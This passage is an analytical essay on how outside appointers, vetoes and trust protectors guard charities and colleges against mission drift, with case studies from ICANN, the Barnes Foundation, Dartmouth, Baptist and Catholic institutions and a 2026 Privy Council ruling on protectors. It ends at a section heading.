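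The Empowered Community's strongest powers are dismissing directors and blocking changes to the rules. Before taking office, each director signs a letter of resignation that takes effect if the community removes her. The board cannot abolish the Empowered Community or change its composition without the community's consent. It also cannot enlarge itself over the community's objection, because the bylaws set the number of directors and the community can block any bylaw change.

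Using these powers takes organisation. In the November 2015 plan, anyone could start a petition, but one of the groups had to adopt it within fifteen days and a second had to support it before the community would hold even a conference call. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* notes that the groups' representatives can only pass on their groups' decisions. This makes the Empowered Community hard to capture, but it could also make it slow to respond to drift. Approving rule changes is easier because the board has to bring them to the community. In May 2026 ICANN's secretary sent the community another set of fundamental bylaw amendments, which it discussed at an ICANN forum in June (ICANN, 2026).

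### Dilution at the Barnes and at Dartmouth

A board that finds outside directors inconvenient can add new seats without removing theirs. The outside body keeps its right to appoint, and its directors still attend and vote, but they are outvoted more often.

Albert Barnes set up the Barnes Foundation near Philadelphia in 1922 to hold his art collection and teach from it. He fixed the board at five trustees. Shortly before he died in 1951, he arranged for Lincoln University, a historically Black university in Pennsylvania, to nominate trustees for four of the five seats as the original trustees died or left. By the end of the 1980s, Lincoln's nominees controlled the board.

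In 2002 the foundation was short of money, and its trustees asked a county court to let them enlarge the board to fifteen and move the collection to Philadelphia. Lincoln had appointed most of these trustees, which shows how little an appointer can count on its appointees to defend its power. They may also have been right to put the foundation's survival first. Lincoln, which depended on the state for part of its budget, opposed the request but dropped its opposition in 2003 after the governor and attorney general helped to broker a settlement. In January 2004 the judge approved a board of fifteen with five Lincoln nominees, which gave the university one more seat but reduced its share of the board from 80% to 33%.

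New Hampshire's legislature used this technique against Dartmouth College in 1816. In 1891 the college agreed to let its alumni nominate five trustees, as many as the board chose for itself, and it kept the two groups equal as the board grew. By 2007 the board had eight alumni trustees, eight "charter" trustees it had selected itself, the college president and the state governor.

Alumni could get onto the ballot by petition, and between 2004 and 2007 petition candidates who criticised the college's direction won four alumni seats in a row. On 8 September 2007 the board voted to add eight more charter trustees. It argued that it needed a wider range of skills and that the alumni elections had become divisive. Critics replied that the board was diluting the influence of trustees it had failed to defeat in elections, and both explanations could be true. The alumni kept their eight seats, but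 the board grew from eighteen members to twenty-six.

The change mattered most for votes that need more than a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, like the one in Mayer's sample clauses, Lincoln's four nominees on a board of five could have passed or blocked any measure. On a board of fifteen, Lincoln's five nominees could not block a measure that all ten other trustees supported. Dartmouth's eight alumni trustees could have blocked a two-thirds vote on a board of eighteen. They could not do so on the enlarged board if all eighteen other trustees voted together, because eighteen votes are enough to pass a measure.

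*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* had stopped the state from enlarging the college's board, but it did not stop the trustees from doing so. The Association of Alumni sued in October 2007, arguing that the 1891 agreement was a binding contract. A judge let the case proceed, but the alumni who cared about parity lost it partly because other alumni did not want to fight for it. In June 2008, alumni elected new leaders for the association, who withdrew the suit.

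California law gives members some protection against dilution that it does not give designators. If the bylaws fix the board's size, only the members can change it, according to Sidley Austin and Adler & Colvin. A designator can block the change only if the governing documents give it a veto. If the bylaws set a range, such as five to fifteen directors, the board can choose any number within it. A founder who gives an outsider two seats but allows a range for convenience lets the board dilute those seats by adding directors.

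### The Sierra Club's open electorate

A large membership is hard to dilute and even harder to intimidate, but anyone who joins can vote. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, had about 750,000 members in 2004 and elected five of its fifteen directors each year, usually with only about one member in ten voting. Members had fought for years over immigration, which some wanted to restrict because they thought population growth harmed the environment. In a 1998 ballot, about 60% of voters chose to keep the club neutral on the issue.

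In 2004 three supporters of lower immigration ran for the board: Frank Morris, David Pimentel and Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Paul Watson, a director whom members had elected the year before, had said publicly that he and his allies needed only three more seats to control the board. Some anti-immigration groups outside the club urged their supporters to join and vote. Former club presidents and other opponents organised a campaign against what they called a hostile takeover, and the dispute reached the national press.

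About 170,000 members, or nearly 23%, voted, and all three candidates lost by wide margins. A group of members later sued unsuccessfully, arguing that the club's leaders had unfairly used its resources to influence the result.

The attempt looked plausible beforehand and hopeless afterwards because of turnout. Suppose the weakest of the five mainstream candidates gets votes from 40% of ordinary voters. At the usual turnout that is 30,000 votes, and an organised group could beat it by recruiting slightly more than 30,000 new members. If membership cost $25, the fees would total about $750,000, a small price for influence over one of the country's best-known environmental groups. At the 2004 turnout the group would need about 68,000 recruits and $1.7 million, and the larger campaign would be harder to hide.

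The election shows that an open electorate can defeat a capture attempt once members know about it. It is weaker evidence about quiet attempts, because the Sierra Club's defenders had famous opponents, months of warning and a subject that members already cared about. It is also debatable whether this was capture. Lamm, Morris and Pimentel ran openly under the club's rules, and a member who agreed with them could reasonably have called their candidacy a campaign to change policy. The outside recruitment came closer to capture because it encouraged people to join the club in order to vote.

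### When an outside appointer helps

An outside appointer protects a mission only if its interests are steady and mostly separate from the charity's money. Lincoln University probably cared about the Barnes, but it also needed the state's goodwill. Harbour Street's school district would be under similar pressure whenever its budget fell. Lowe could reduce the risk by giving one seat to the district and one to a body that gains nothing from school spending, such as a local children's charity. Neither would control both seats, and if one changed its views, as churches and universities sometimes do, the other might not.

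The appointer also has to pay attention for decades, and most organisations have no reason to. Lowe's bylaws could require the school to send both appointers an annual report with its accounts and the number of children taking lessons. The bylaws could also let another named body fill any seat that an appointer left empty for ninety days. That body should not be the board, because the directors would then gain a seat whenever an appointer failed to fill one in time.

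With two of five seats, the outsiders could not run the school, and if a majority of directors prefer concerts, the concerts will continue. But the outsiders would see the accounts, could sue as directors, and could block any amendment that needed two-thirds of all five seats. The bylaws should protect that position by defining the outside seats as two-fifths of the board, rounded up, instead of as two. They should also set an exact board size, require both appointers' written consent to change any of these provisions, and state that silence never counts as consent. On a board of fifteen, the outsiders would then hold six seats, and the other nine directors would be one vote short of two-thirds.

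## Church colleges and appointment by denominations

American churches founded hundreds of colleges, mostly to train ministers and educate their members' children, and many kept the right to choose the trustees. Some churches have since lost that right or given it up, while others still use it. Church colleges are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether outside appointment protects a mission, since many began with similar missions and have had a century or more to drift. But a college that wanted independence from its church may already have been changing, so its later history doesn't show what independence caused.

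Baptist colleges are especially useful to compare because several changed their rules for choosing trustees within about twenty years of each other. Baptist churches have no bishops, but they send delegates, called messengers, to the annual meetings of a state convention, which traditionally chose the trustees of Baptist colleges in its state. Churches also send messengers to the national Southern Baptist Convention, which runs six seminaries. Conservatives began winning the presidency of the national convention in 1979, and college trustees with more moderate views feared that conservatives would take control of the state conventions too.

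### Wake Forest, Furman and Baylor

Wake Forest University in North Carolina began trying to loosen its ties to the state convention in 1979. It wanted more academic freedom and the right to choose non-Baptist trustees, according to the encyclopedia article *Wake Forest University*. A December 1985 newspaper headline, listed in the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, reads "WFU ignores convention, alters selection of trustees". From 1986 the university and the convention had only a voluntary "fraternal" relationship. Baptist Press' *Shared leadership fails in N.C.; Baptists to cut Wake Forest ties* reported that the convention moved to cut its last constitutional ties to the university in 1999, after a campus deli sold alcohol and the university did not prohibit a same-sex union ceremony in its chapel. Wake Forest is now nonsectarian.

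Trustees at Furman University in South Carolina took the power to choose their own successors in 1990. The state Baptist convention contested the change at first, but in 1992 it voted to end its relationship with the university.

The Baptist General Convention of Texas had elected the whole board of Baylor University since 1886. On 21 September 1990 the trustees amended the charter without the convention's agreement and began choosing most of their own successors. According to Baptist News Global, they wanted to prevent a "fundamentalist takeover". The convention kept the right to elect a quarter of the board, and an agreement in 1991 required every regent, as Baylor now called its trustees, to be a Baptist. The regents later voted to shrink the board from 36 members to 16. Because the convention was entitled to a proportion of the seats, this would have cut its seats from nine to four but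 left its share unchanged.

The religious requirement did not last as well. In February 2011 the regents voted to let other Christians fill up to a quarter of the board. Inside Higher Ed reported that the convention opposed this and had rejected a similar proposal from Houston Baptist University the year before, because church leaders thought non-Baptist trustees would dilute the university's identity. By then 5,287 of Baylor's 14,900 students were Baptists, according to Baylor Magazine's *Board welcomes leadership of fellow Christians*. The convention was giving Baylor about $2.8 million a year, including scholarships for ministerial students (Baptist Standard's *Baylor regents vote to allow non-Baptists on board*), or roughly $190 per student, so it had little leverage over the university. That October the convention accepted a new agreement that gave Baylor more influence over who sat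 on the board.

In 1990, Baylor gave up most of an outside check on its board to escape a conservative takeover that never came. Conservatives won most of the state conventions, but not those in Texas and Virginia. Baylor's trustees couldn't have known this at the time, and Texas conservatives might have fought harder for their convention if it had still controlled Baylor.

Some conventions have agreed to let their colleges choose their own trustees. In 2007 the North Carolina convention's directors adopted a plan to let five more colleges elect their trustees and to phase out the convention's direct funding of them over four years. Baptist News Global's *Plan allows N.C. colleges to elect trustees but give up funding* (2007) reported that the colleges supported the plan, which was meant to avoid a showdown over control.

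### The dissolution of Shorter College

In 1959 Shorter College in Georgia gave its state convention the exclusive right to name its trustees, in return for money. For about forty years the convention chose them from lists the college supplied, so the college largely picked its own board. The convention stopped using the lists in 2001. Meanwhile, the college's accreditor was questioning whether the convention had too much control, and Shorter risked losing its accreditation.

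The board responded by voting to "dissolve" the college. It transferred all the assets, including the name, to a foundation that would call itself Shorter College and continue teaching under directors whom the convention could not appoint or remove.

In May 2005, the Georgia Supreme Court voted four to three to reject the trustees' attempt to dissolve the college corporation. Writing for the majority in *Shorter College v. Baptist Convention of Georgia*, Carley (2005) accepted that the trustees had acted in good faith to protect the college's accreditation. But he reasoned that dissolving a corporation means winding up its business, and the college planned to continue exactly as before. Chief Justice Fletcher dissented, arguing that the trustees owed their duty to the college's mission, and that keeping its accreditation served that mission better than obeying the convention.

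The ruling left a gap in the convention's protection. The charter and state law let the trustees vote for a real dissolution without the convention's consent, so they could lawfully have closed Shorter and given all its assets to another existing college. A founder who gives an outside body control of appointments should also require that body's consent to a dissolution.

The convention's trustees eventually used their power in 2011, when they adopted a faith statement and a "personal lifestyle statement" that condemned homosexuality, premarital sex and public drinking. Banks (2012), in *Faculty leave Baptist university over lifestyle statement*, reported that 36 of about 100 full-time faculty had resigned and that at least 25 of them cited one of the statements. Shorter said that 20 to 25 usually left each spring, according to Townhall (2012), so the increase was smaller than the headlines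 suggested, though so many would probably not otherwise have left over doctrine. Enrolment later fell by about 10%. Shorter's president defended the policy, saying that without it the university would have become Christian "in name only".

### One missing clause in Missouri

In 2000 and 2001, the boards of five organisations tied to the Missouri Baptist Convention made themselves self-perpetuating. They were Missouri Baptist University, a retirement home called The Baptist Home, the Missouri Baptist Foundation, the Windermere conference centre and the newspaper *Word & Way*. The Pathway (2017), the convention's newspaper, reported estimates that their combined assets were worth more than $250 million.

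The convention had appointed all 27 of the university's trustees. The university's articles let the board amend them "subject to the approval" of the convention, but in 2001 the trustees filed new articles that removed all the convention's rights, without seeking its approval. The Baptist Home did much the same and refused to seat the trustees the convention sent. It had also moved endowment money into a new foundation without the convention's approval.

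The convention sued in August 2002. Its case against Windermere failed because the conference centre's articles let the convention choose trustees but didn't require its consent to amendments. The board could therefore delete the convention's right to appoint, and the convention had no standing to object. The Pathway (2009) reported that a judge asked at a hearing whether a consent clause would have avoided the dispute, and Windermere's lawyer agreed that it would. The convention finally lost the centre and its 1,300 acres in 2014.

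The foundation, the university and the home all had consent clauses, and the convention won all three cases. It dropped its claim against the newspaper. In *Executive Board of the Missouri Baptist Convention v. Missouri Baptist University* (2019), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that such a clause gave the convention enforceable rights even though it wasn't a legal member of the organisations involved. These cases come close to a natural experiment, because the same convention faced similar rebellions at the same time and the result depended largely on one sentence in each charter.

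But the convention took more than sixteen years to win. The university's old articles had required trustees to step down for a year after three three-year terms, so under that rule every trustee who broke away would have had to leave the board long before then. A consent clause would have worked much faster if state officials had refused to accept an amendment without the required consent.

The university also argued that the convention had changed. It described "Project 1000", a campaign to recruit messengers who would elect conservatives, and alleged that the convention had demanded that its colleges teach nothing contrary to a seven-day creation about 6,000 years ago. The court refused to consider this defence, partly because the university had pleaded it badly and partly because judges would have had to take sides in a religious dispute. A church that appoints trustees can therefore move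 far from its earlier views and still have courts enforce its rights. A secular appointer might not get the same deference.

The articles of Southern Methodist University in Dallas described it as "forever owned, maintained and controlled" by a regional Methodist conference. After the national church tightened enforcement of its bans on gay clergy and same-sex marriage in 2019, the university's board deleted the conference's rights. A bishop cast the only vote against, and the board later ended his membership. UM News' *Church, SMU resolve legal dispute* reports that the church dropped its bans in 2024, the Texas Supreme Court let the conference pursue its lawsuit in June 2025, and the two sides settled in March 2026 with new articles that preserved their relationship. If the board had waited, it might have avoided the lawsuit, but in 2019 it had no particular reason to expect the church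 to drop its bans.

### The Southern Baptist seminaries

The national convention kept its right to appoint seminary trustees, and conservatives gained control of that right by winning elections. They persuaded like-minded churches to send as many messengers as the rules allowed, at least for the vote on the convention's president. In 1990 they won their twelfth presidential election in a row, by 58% to 42% (Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists* (1990)).

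The president chooses trustees only indirectly. According to *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1989), a report by the American Association of University Professors, he names a Committee on Committees, which picks a second committee, which nominates trustees for a vote at the next convention. A president elected in 1979 therefore needed about two years to get his first allies onto a board, and they could fill only vacant seats.

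Conservatives gained a narrow majority on the board of Southeastern Seminary in North Carolina in June 1987, eight years after their first presidential victory. A rough calculation gives a slightly earlier date. The board had thirty trustees. If each served ten years, three seats would open every year, and a group that began filling them in 1981 would hold eighteen by 1986.

By March 1987 the trustees were almost evenly divided, and they approved Elizabeth Barnes as a theology professor by 14 votes to 13. Members of a board committee had earlier questioned her for three hours about the Bible, including whether Adam and Eve were historical figures. That October, at its first meeting with a conservative majority, the board vowed to hire only people who believed in inerrancy, the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors, even about history or science. The president and the dean of faculty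 announced their resignations, and six other administrators left. According to the AAUP, most of the new trustees had never visited the campus before their appointment.

At Southern Seminary in Kentucky, the oldest of the six, conservatives held a majority of the board by 1990. In 1993 the board elected Albert Mohler as president, and he required all faculty to accept inerrancy. According to Baptist News Global, about 60% of the faculty left after a dispute in 1994 over Molly Marshall, the first woman to teach theology there. It took conservatives at least fifteen years from first winning the presidency of the Southern Baptist Convention to replace most of Southern's faculty.

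Southern Baptist moderates had plenty of warning and organised against the takeover, but they kept losing the elections. The slow chain of committees delayed the change but gave them no way to stop it. At the Sierra Club, publicity brought out voters who opposed the insurgents, whereas many Southern Baptists agreed with the insurgents in their denomination.

The seminary's own history, Southern Seminary's *Resurgence*, presents these events as a return to the founders' vision. Former Southeastern professors and their supporters describe a takeover by "outside forces", which is hard to accept literally because the convention had founded Southeastern, paid much of its costs and always elected its trustees. But legal authority to change a board doesn't settle whether the new board is faithful to the mission.

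Both sides could appeal to the 1858 confession that every professor at Southeastern had to subscribe to publicly. One article calls the Bible the only sufficient and authoritative rule of saving knowledge, and another protects liberty of conscience from human doctrines. Randall Lolley, the president who resigned, suggested that Southern Baptists had changed more since Southeastern opened in 1951 than the seminary had.

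The conservatives have a stronger claim at Southern than at Southeastern. Southern's founders had enforced limits on what professors taught about the Bible, and in 1879 Crawford Toy resigned over his views on its inspiration. Southeastern had been more liberal for most of its life, and its faculty had shared in appointments, so its new board broke with the seminary's tradition. Even so, this counts as capture only if that tradition, rather than the beliefs of the churches that funded the seminary, defined its purpose.

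The convention still uses two committees to choose trustees. Willy Rice, whom messengers elected president in 2026, has complained of drift in the denomination, according to 560 The Answer's *Southern Baptists elect new president who decried 'drift' in conservative denomination*. So the winners of the earlier struggle now face accusations of drift from people to their right.

### Catholic universities and lay boards

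Catholic universities changed their boards with much less litigation, because the religious orders that ran them usually led the change. In 1967 Saint Louis University, a Jesuit school, and the University of Notre Dame, which belonged to the Congregation of Holy Cross, replaced boards of priests with boards that had many lay members. University leaders wanted trustees who could raise money and manage large institutions. They also worried about public funding. In 1966 Maryland's highest court had struck down state grants to several church colleges after considering, among other things, who governed them.

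In July 1967, Catholic educators meeting at Land O'Lakes, Wisconsin, declared that a university needed autonomy from any authority outside the academic community, including the clergy. Some religious orders kept no role in their colleges afterwards. Webster College in Missouri, which the Sisters of Loretto had founded, passed to a lay board in 1967 and became secular.

Notre Dame kept a body of twelve Fellows above its new board. Six of them are Holy Cross priests, and the Fellows choose their own successors. They elect the trustees, control the bylaws and must preserve the university's Catholic character. The trustees run the university and choose its president, who must be a Holy Cross priest. Many colleges founded by orders of nuns kept a similar upper tier, in which the order's leaders must approve changes to the mission, sales of major property or closure. Catholic hospitals use similar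 reserved powers.

The upper tier has protected Notre Dame's formal identity for almost sixty years, but the trustees and Fellows do not hire each professor. Wilson Miscamble, a historian and Holy Cross priest at Notre Dame, wrote in 2007 that the Catholic share of its faculty had fallen from about 85% in the 1970s to little more than half. People who think a Catholic university needs mostly Catholic professors would call that drift, while others might say the university became better at research and remained Catholic. The change happened through thousands of hiring decisions, as Harbour Street's did through its annual budgets, so a power to veto charter amendments could not have stopped it.

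### Did the colleges drift before they left?

The best-known historians of this subject place much of the drift away from religion before the formal break with the church. James Burtchaell, a priest and former provost of Notre Dame, examined seventeen colleges from seven Christian traditions in *The Dying of the Light* (1998). He found that presidents and professors who still professed loyalty to the church had often let religion become marginal long before anyone changed the charter. They hired staff for academic ability and considered candidates' faith less and less, while the churches contributed too little money to have much influence.

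George Marsden reached a related conclusion about leading Protestant universities in *The Soul of the American University* (1994). He argued that the universities' own leaders did much more than secular outsiders to drop narrower religious requirements. These leaders wanted to serve the whole nation and meet scientific standards, and they often thought the change advanced a broad form of Christianity.

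However, some colleges cut their church ties to qualify for Andrew Carnegie's pension fund for professors, which from 1906 excluded colleges under denominational control. These colleges may not have cared much about the connection anyway, but the offer came from outside, so at least some departures had a cause other than a decline in the college's own faith.

These seventeen detailed histories are good evidence of how colleges changed, but they can't establish how often colleges secularised under each type of board. Estimating that rate would require following a large number of colleges and recording faculty religion, required worship and admissions rules for decades before and after each change in appointment. A comparison of today's church-controlled and independent colleges couldn't separate the effects of leaving church control from the reasons colleges left.

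Wake Forest fits Burtchaell's account, since it wanted non-Baptist trustees years before it took control of its board. Baylor fits less well, because its trustees broke from the convention's control mainly out of fear that the convention would change, and twenty years later they still reserved three-quarters of the board for Baptists. The two universities adopted self-selection within five years of each other but then drifted from the denomination at different speeds, so self-selection alone can't explain what happened to them. However, Baylor also kept some convention seats and a religious test for regents, either of which may have slowed its drift.

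Shorter gives the best evidence that control of appointments can change a college. Its trustees had tried to leave the convention, but the Georgia Supreme Court ruled by a single vote that the convention could choose their successors. If one judge had voted the other way, the old board would probably have kept control, and it is hard to imagine that board adopting the lifestyle statement. The convention had held the same legal right for the four decades before 2001, but the right made little difference while the convention chose from the college's lists.

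Outside appointment also failed to make trustees loyal to the appointer. Baptist conventions had appointed the boards that broke away from them at Baylor, Shorter and Missouri Baptist University. Even a reliable Baptist might, after a few years on the board, care more about the university's accreditation or academic freedom than about the convention's authority.

Colleges with different kinds of boards have kept a strong religious identity. In *Quality with Soul* (2001), the theologian Robert Benne studied six that he thought had succeeded, including Wheaton College in Illinois and Calvin College in Michigan. Wheaton has a self-selecting board and belongs to no denomination, while Calvin's trustees answer to the Christian Reformed Church. Both require their professors to affirm a statement of faith. Because Benne chose only successes, his book can't show how often such a rule works, and a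 determined board could repeal the rule. But a hiring rule affects every faculty appointment, including those the trustees never see. At Harbour Street, the nearest equivalent would be a clause in the articles that reserved most of each year's budget for free lessons and could be changed only with the outside appointers' consent.

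## Members and protectors with veto rights

Many Catholic religious orders that founded hospitals and colleges kept some control over them through vetoes. An order with reserved powers could let doctors and businesspeople run a hospital but still prevent them from selling it. In a trust, a protector can hold a similar veto.

### What a hospital's sponsor must approve

A Catholic hospital's sponsor, traditionally an order of nuns or a diocese, links the hospital to the Church but does not manage it. The sponsor acts through a short list of reserved powers, which may include confirming trustees and the chief executive and changing the mission (Bouchard 2023, *The Evolution of Sponsorship Models*). Sometimes the order is the hospital corporation's only legal member, which lets it appoint and remove trustees itself, as *Religious Identity and the Health Care Market* explains. Reserved powers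 belong to civil corporate law, as Health Progress, the Catholic Health Association's journal, points out, although many people in Catholic health care came to believe that church law dictated these arrangements. An order that wants a court to enforce its veto should therefore write it into the hospital's articles or bylaws.

Catholic Medical Center, a New Hampshire hospital, had an unusually detailed list. Its bylaws, which date from after a 2016 affiliation agreement, gave it two members, CMC Healthcare System and GraniteOne Health.

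| Board decision | Member whose approval it needed |
|---|---|
| Change the hospital's purposes or its ethical and religious standards | CMC Healthcare System |
| Appoint or remove a trustee | CMC Healthcare System |
| Dissolve the hospital corporation | CMC Healthcare System |
| Merge, start a joint venture or sell substantially all the assets | Both |
| Borrow, invest or sell operating assets above $3 million, with some exceptions | Both |
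| Adopt the annual budgets | Both |
| Appoint the chief executive and set the pay | Both |
| Adopt strategic plans, or start and end clinical programmes | GraniteOne Health |

The local bishop also had to approve new trustees, the board's chair and the chief executive, and his decision prevailed if he and the members disagreed. The members could reject budgets, so they could have objected to the kind of slow change that Edith Lowe's niece could only watch at the Harbour Street Music School. But the bylaws barred them from using their powers to "initiate or require" anything. CMC Healthcare System could reject any candidate for trustee, but then had to wait for the board to recommend another.

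### Vetoes used and given up

A veto can be expensive. St. Peter's Medical Center, a Catholic hospital in New Jersey, planned to combine operations with Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital, less than a mile away, and the two expected to save $75 million over five years. The Vatican vetoed the plan even though Robert Wood Johnson had agreed not to perform procedures that conflict with Catholic teaching, according to *Vatican vetoes merger of New Jersey hospitals*.

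Saint Louis University wanted to sell its hospital to Tenet, a for-profit company, for $300 million. The archbishop wanted it to accept $200 million from a group of Catholic hospitals instead, the National Catholic Reporter reported in 1997. Tenet got the hospital despite his objection and worries at the Vatican. St. Louis Public Radio later reported that the hospital would return to a Catholic system.

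The orders behind Trinity Health, one of the largest Catholic hospital systems, gave up their vetoes voluntarily. From 2000 to 2009, the Sisters of the Holy Cross and a community of the Sisters of Mercy appointed the members of Trinity's sponsor, Catholic Health Ministries, and changes to its purpose and bylaws needed their approval. *Sponsors and Board Share Canonical, Civil Missions* (Dreher and Werthman, 2017) reports that the orders became concerned about duplicated work. Since January 2010, the sponsor has chosen its own members. The same people form the hospital system's board, according to Trinity Health's *Our Sponsor Catholic Health Ministries*.

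Bouchard calls this a mirror board and warns that one role may be absorbed into the other. Dreher, who has chaired Trinity's board, and Werthman, who has chaired its sponsor, think it has made the mission part of every business decision, because all the trustees now study the sisters' history and Catholic teaching. They may be right, but their evidence is mostly trustees' opinions of their own work. A small outside check remains, since orders that joined through a later merger can each appoint someone to ratify changes to the founding principles.

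The sisters may not have had a better long-term option. Bouchard expects some founding orders to die out, and the Vatican has rejected at least one new sponsor that could not guarantee a supply of nuns or other members of religious orders. SSM Health, another Catholic system, still has a separate nine-member board to keep it within church rules. KFF Health News reported that three of the members were nuns.

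### Protectors and the X Trusts

Families began to add protectors to offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. Briggs and Richards (2026) explain why in *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)*, a ruling of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda. A family in England that moved its trust to Bermuda would usually have to rely on a local trust company it barely knew, so it gave a veto to someone closer to home. Marshall (2013), in *Trusts & Estates Law*, describes American owners who used protectors to keep indirect control of property they had put in foreign trusts to escape creditors and taxes. Several American states later allowed similar trusts, which also used protectors.

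A protector can usually veto large payments and often has a say in hiring and dismissing trustees. Some protectors can also add or exclude beneficiaries, change which country's law governs the trust, or amend its terms.

The dispute that reached the Privy Council concerned the X Trusts, a group of family trusts that together held billions of pounds. Their trustees needed the protectors' written consent to pay out capital or to sell or vote shares in a family company. In 2017 the trustees began planning to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two-thirds to one and one-third to the other. The protectors thought the split unfair and feared that the company shares would lose value if the branches could not agree on how to vote them. They expected to refuse consent, and the trustees asked the Bermuda courts whether the protectors could do so.

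When a protector may refuse consent depends on how her role is understood. On the narrow view, she only checks that the trustees have acted properly, and she must consent to anything that reasonable, well-informed trustees could decide. On the wider view, she judges the merits for herself. Suppose a 19-year-old asks the trustees for £2 million and they agree. The gift is generous but not irrational, so on the narrow view the protector has to approve it. On the wider view, she can refuse because she thinks he is too young to have so much money.

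Two Bermuda courts chose the narrow view, that protectors may only block unlawful acts, partly because they feared deadlock. On 19 March 2026 the Privy Council reversed them and held that the protectors could decide afresh. Briggs and Richards reasoned that someone whose consent is required is normally free to refuse it, as a landlord is when a tenant asks to keep a pet. The X Trusts' own terms also fitted the wider view better. The protectors could give up their veto permanently, which would be strange if their job was to stop unlawful acts. If the protectors disagreed with each other, the trustees could go ahead after hearing them out, which would make little sense if one of them had said the plan was illegal.

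This is a default, so a founder can choose the narrow role in the trust document. The ruling concerned family trusts, but the wording was standard, and the same reasoning would probably apply to a charity. If Lowe had left her school in an offshore trust with her niece as protector, the niece could refuse a lawful sale of the building at a good price because she thought the children would be worse off.

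### Whom the protector must serve

Both sides accepted that the X Trusts' protectors were fiduciaries, meaning they had to act loyally for the beneficiaries and could not profit from the role. Other trusts give a protector personal powers without such duties, but a court may still limit how he uses them. In a 2013 Bermuda case, a protector who was also the main beneficiary refused to let another beneficiary see the accounts. Under the trust document, he owed nobody a fiduciary duty, but the court still required him to decide in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries.

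A fiduciary protector does not work for the founder. In 2012 a Jersey court said a protector was wrong to see himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes" (the settlor is the person who creates the trust). He could try to see that the trustees took those wishes into account, but his main duty was to the beneficiaries, most of whom wanted him gone. In a charitable trust the equivalent duty would presumably be to the stated purpose. If Lowe cared about violins in particular, she would need to name them in that purpose, because a letter to her niece might carry little weight.

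The founder also has to decide who appoints the next protector. In the X Trusts, each protector could name a successor, and the trustees could appoint one if the protectors had not. This is also self-selection, and it carries the same risk that each choice will be a little further from the one the founder would have made. The X Trusts also suspended the veto whenever there was no protector, so trustees who resented it had a reason to delay appointing one.

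### Trusts with nobody to complain

Beneficiaries of a family trust have a financial reason to watch the trustees, and they can go to court. A trust for a purpose may have nobody in that position. The attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, but courts traditionally treated trusts for other purposes, typically tending a grave or looking after an animal, as unenforceable and let them continue only if the trustee was willing to carry them out. Thomas, Duda and Maurer explain in *Independence With a Purpose* that most states now recognise a wider range of non-charitable purpose trusts. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that 35 states have adopted in some form, limits them to 21 years, while Delaware lets them last indefinitely.

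Under the model law, the trust document can name someone to enforce the purpose, and a court can appoint someone if it does not. Jersey requires such a trust to have an enforcer, who cannot also be a trustee. A protector can refuse a bad proposal, while an enforcer can ask a court to order trustees to do what they have neglected. A founder can give both powers to one person.

Facebook funded its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a Delaware purpose trust, the same kind of trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board. Facebook kept the right to veto changes in how the trust invests its money. This could stop the trustees from losing the Oversight Board's funding on risky investments, but Facebook would have little reason to object if the Oversight Board became too lenient with the company.

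A protector can also help a charitable trust when the attorney general is too busy to act. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Help! Someone Hijacked My Foundation!* (2012), by a lawyer who had seen a client's foundation taken over, describes a hypothetical foundation whose new directors rewrite the charter, hire the president's son as financial adviser and cancel grants to the founder's chosen charities. The founder's lawyer alerts the state and the federal tax authority, but neither acts. The article suggests giving a protector a veto over any change of beneficiary and any payment, including fees. The trustees would also have to notify the protector of proposed changes so that she could veto them.

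It is harder to make the protector herself act. Courts can intervene, but only if somebody asks them to. In an Isle of Man case where a trust could not operate without a protector, the court held that it could appoint one. At a charity, the request would usually come from the attorney general or the trustees, and trustees who want to be left alone will not complain about an inactive protector. Lowe could let a children's charity demand a written explanation from her niece, and replace the niece if she does not answer.

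### Why a veto cannot make a board do its job

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of vetoes to explain why some governments change policy much less than others. In *Veto Players* (2002), he defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. A proposal succeeds only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can therefore rule out some changes but cannot make new ones possible.

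Suppose Harbour Street's budgets need the niece's consent, and last year's split continues if she refuses. The board wants to spend 60% of the budget on concerts and the niece wants to spend 10%. Each prefers a share closer to their own figure. If concerts take 20% now, the niece will reject any increase and the board will not propose a cut, so the share stays at 20%. But if concerts already take 60% when she gets her veto, the share stays at 60%, because the board has no reason to propose a change.

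The right to make proposals gives the board another advantage. Suppose a flood closes the hall and concert spending falls to zero. The niece prefers 10%, so she would accept anything up to 20%, which is no further from 10% than zero is. The board can propose 19%, nearly the most she would accept. Catholic Medical Center's members were in a similar position, since they could respond only to the board's proposals.

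Tsebelis also shows that an additional veto player may have no effect. If Lowe appointed a second protector who wanted to spend 30% on concerts, the new protector would accept every change that both the niece and the board accepted, because his view lies between theirs. He would be useful only if the niece died or stopped paying attention. On a mirror board like Trinity's, where the sponsor and the board are the same people, the sponsor's veto adds no protection.

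A founder can make a veto more effective by specifying what happens when the protector uses it. Under the membership plan that ICANN rejected, two vetoes would have left ICANN running on the previous year's budget, a default that preserves any drift that has already occurred. Lowe's articles could instead require 80% of spending to go to free lessons if no budget is agreed. The niece could then undo fifteen years of drift by refusing one budget, though she still could not ensure that the lessons were good.

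Smith, Gambrell & Russell suggest a harsher device, which they call a poison pill. If trustees go a set period without paying a named school its required share, the trust ends or a new trustee automatically takes over. Unlike a veto, this punishes inaction. But it works only if the founder can define failure in advance. A condition based on the number of children in lessons, for example, would also be met if the school had sensibly switched to lending instruments.

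The niece might also bargain by offering to approve the sale of the building if the board hired two violin teachers. If she is a fiduciary, the Privy Council's ruling would mostly rule this out, because protectors must not use a veto to "cajole" trustees on matters that do not need the protector's consent. Michael Birt, a Jersey judge who had adopted the wider view of protectors in 2021, similarly said that a protector may explain her worries and discuss changes to the plan, but may not announce that she will accept only the decision she would have made herself.

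### Deadlock and silence

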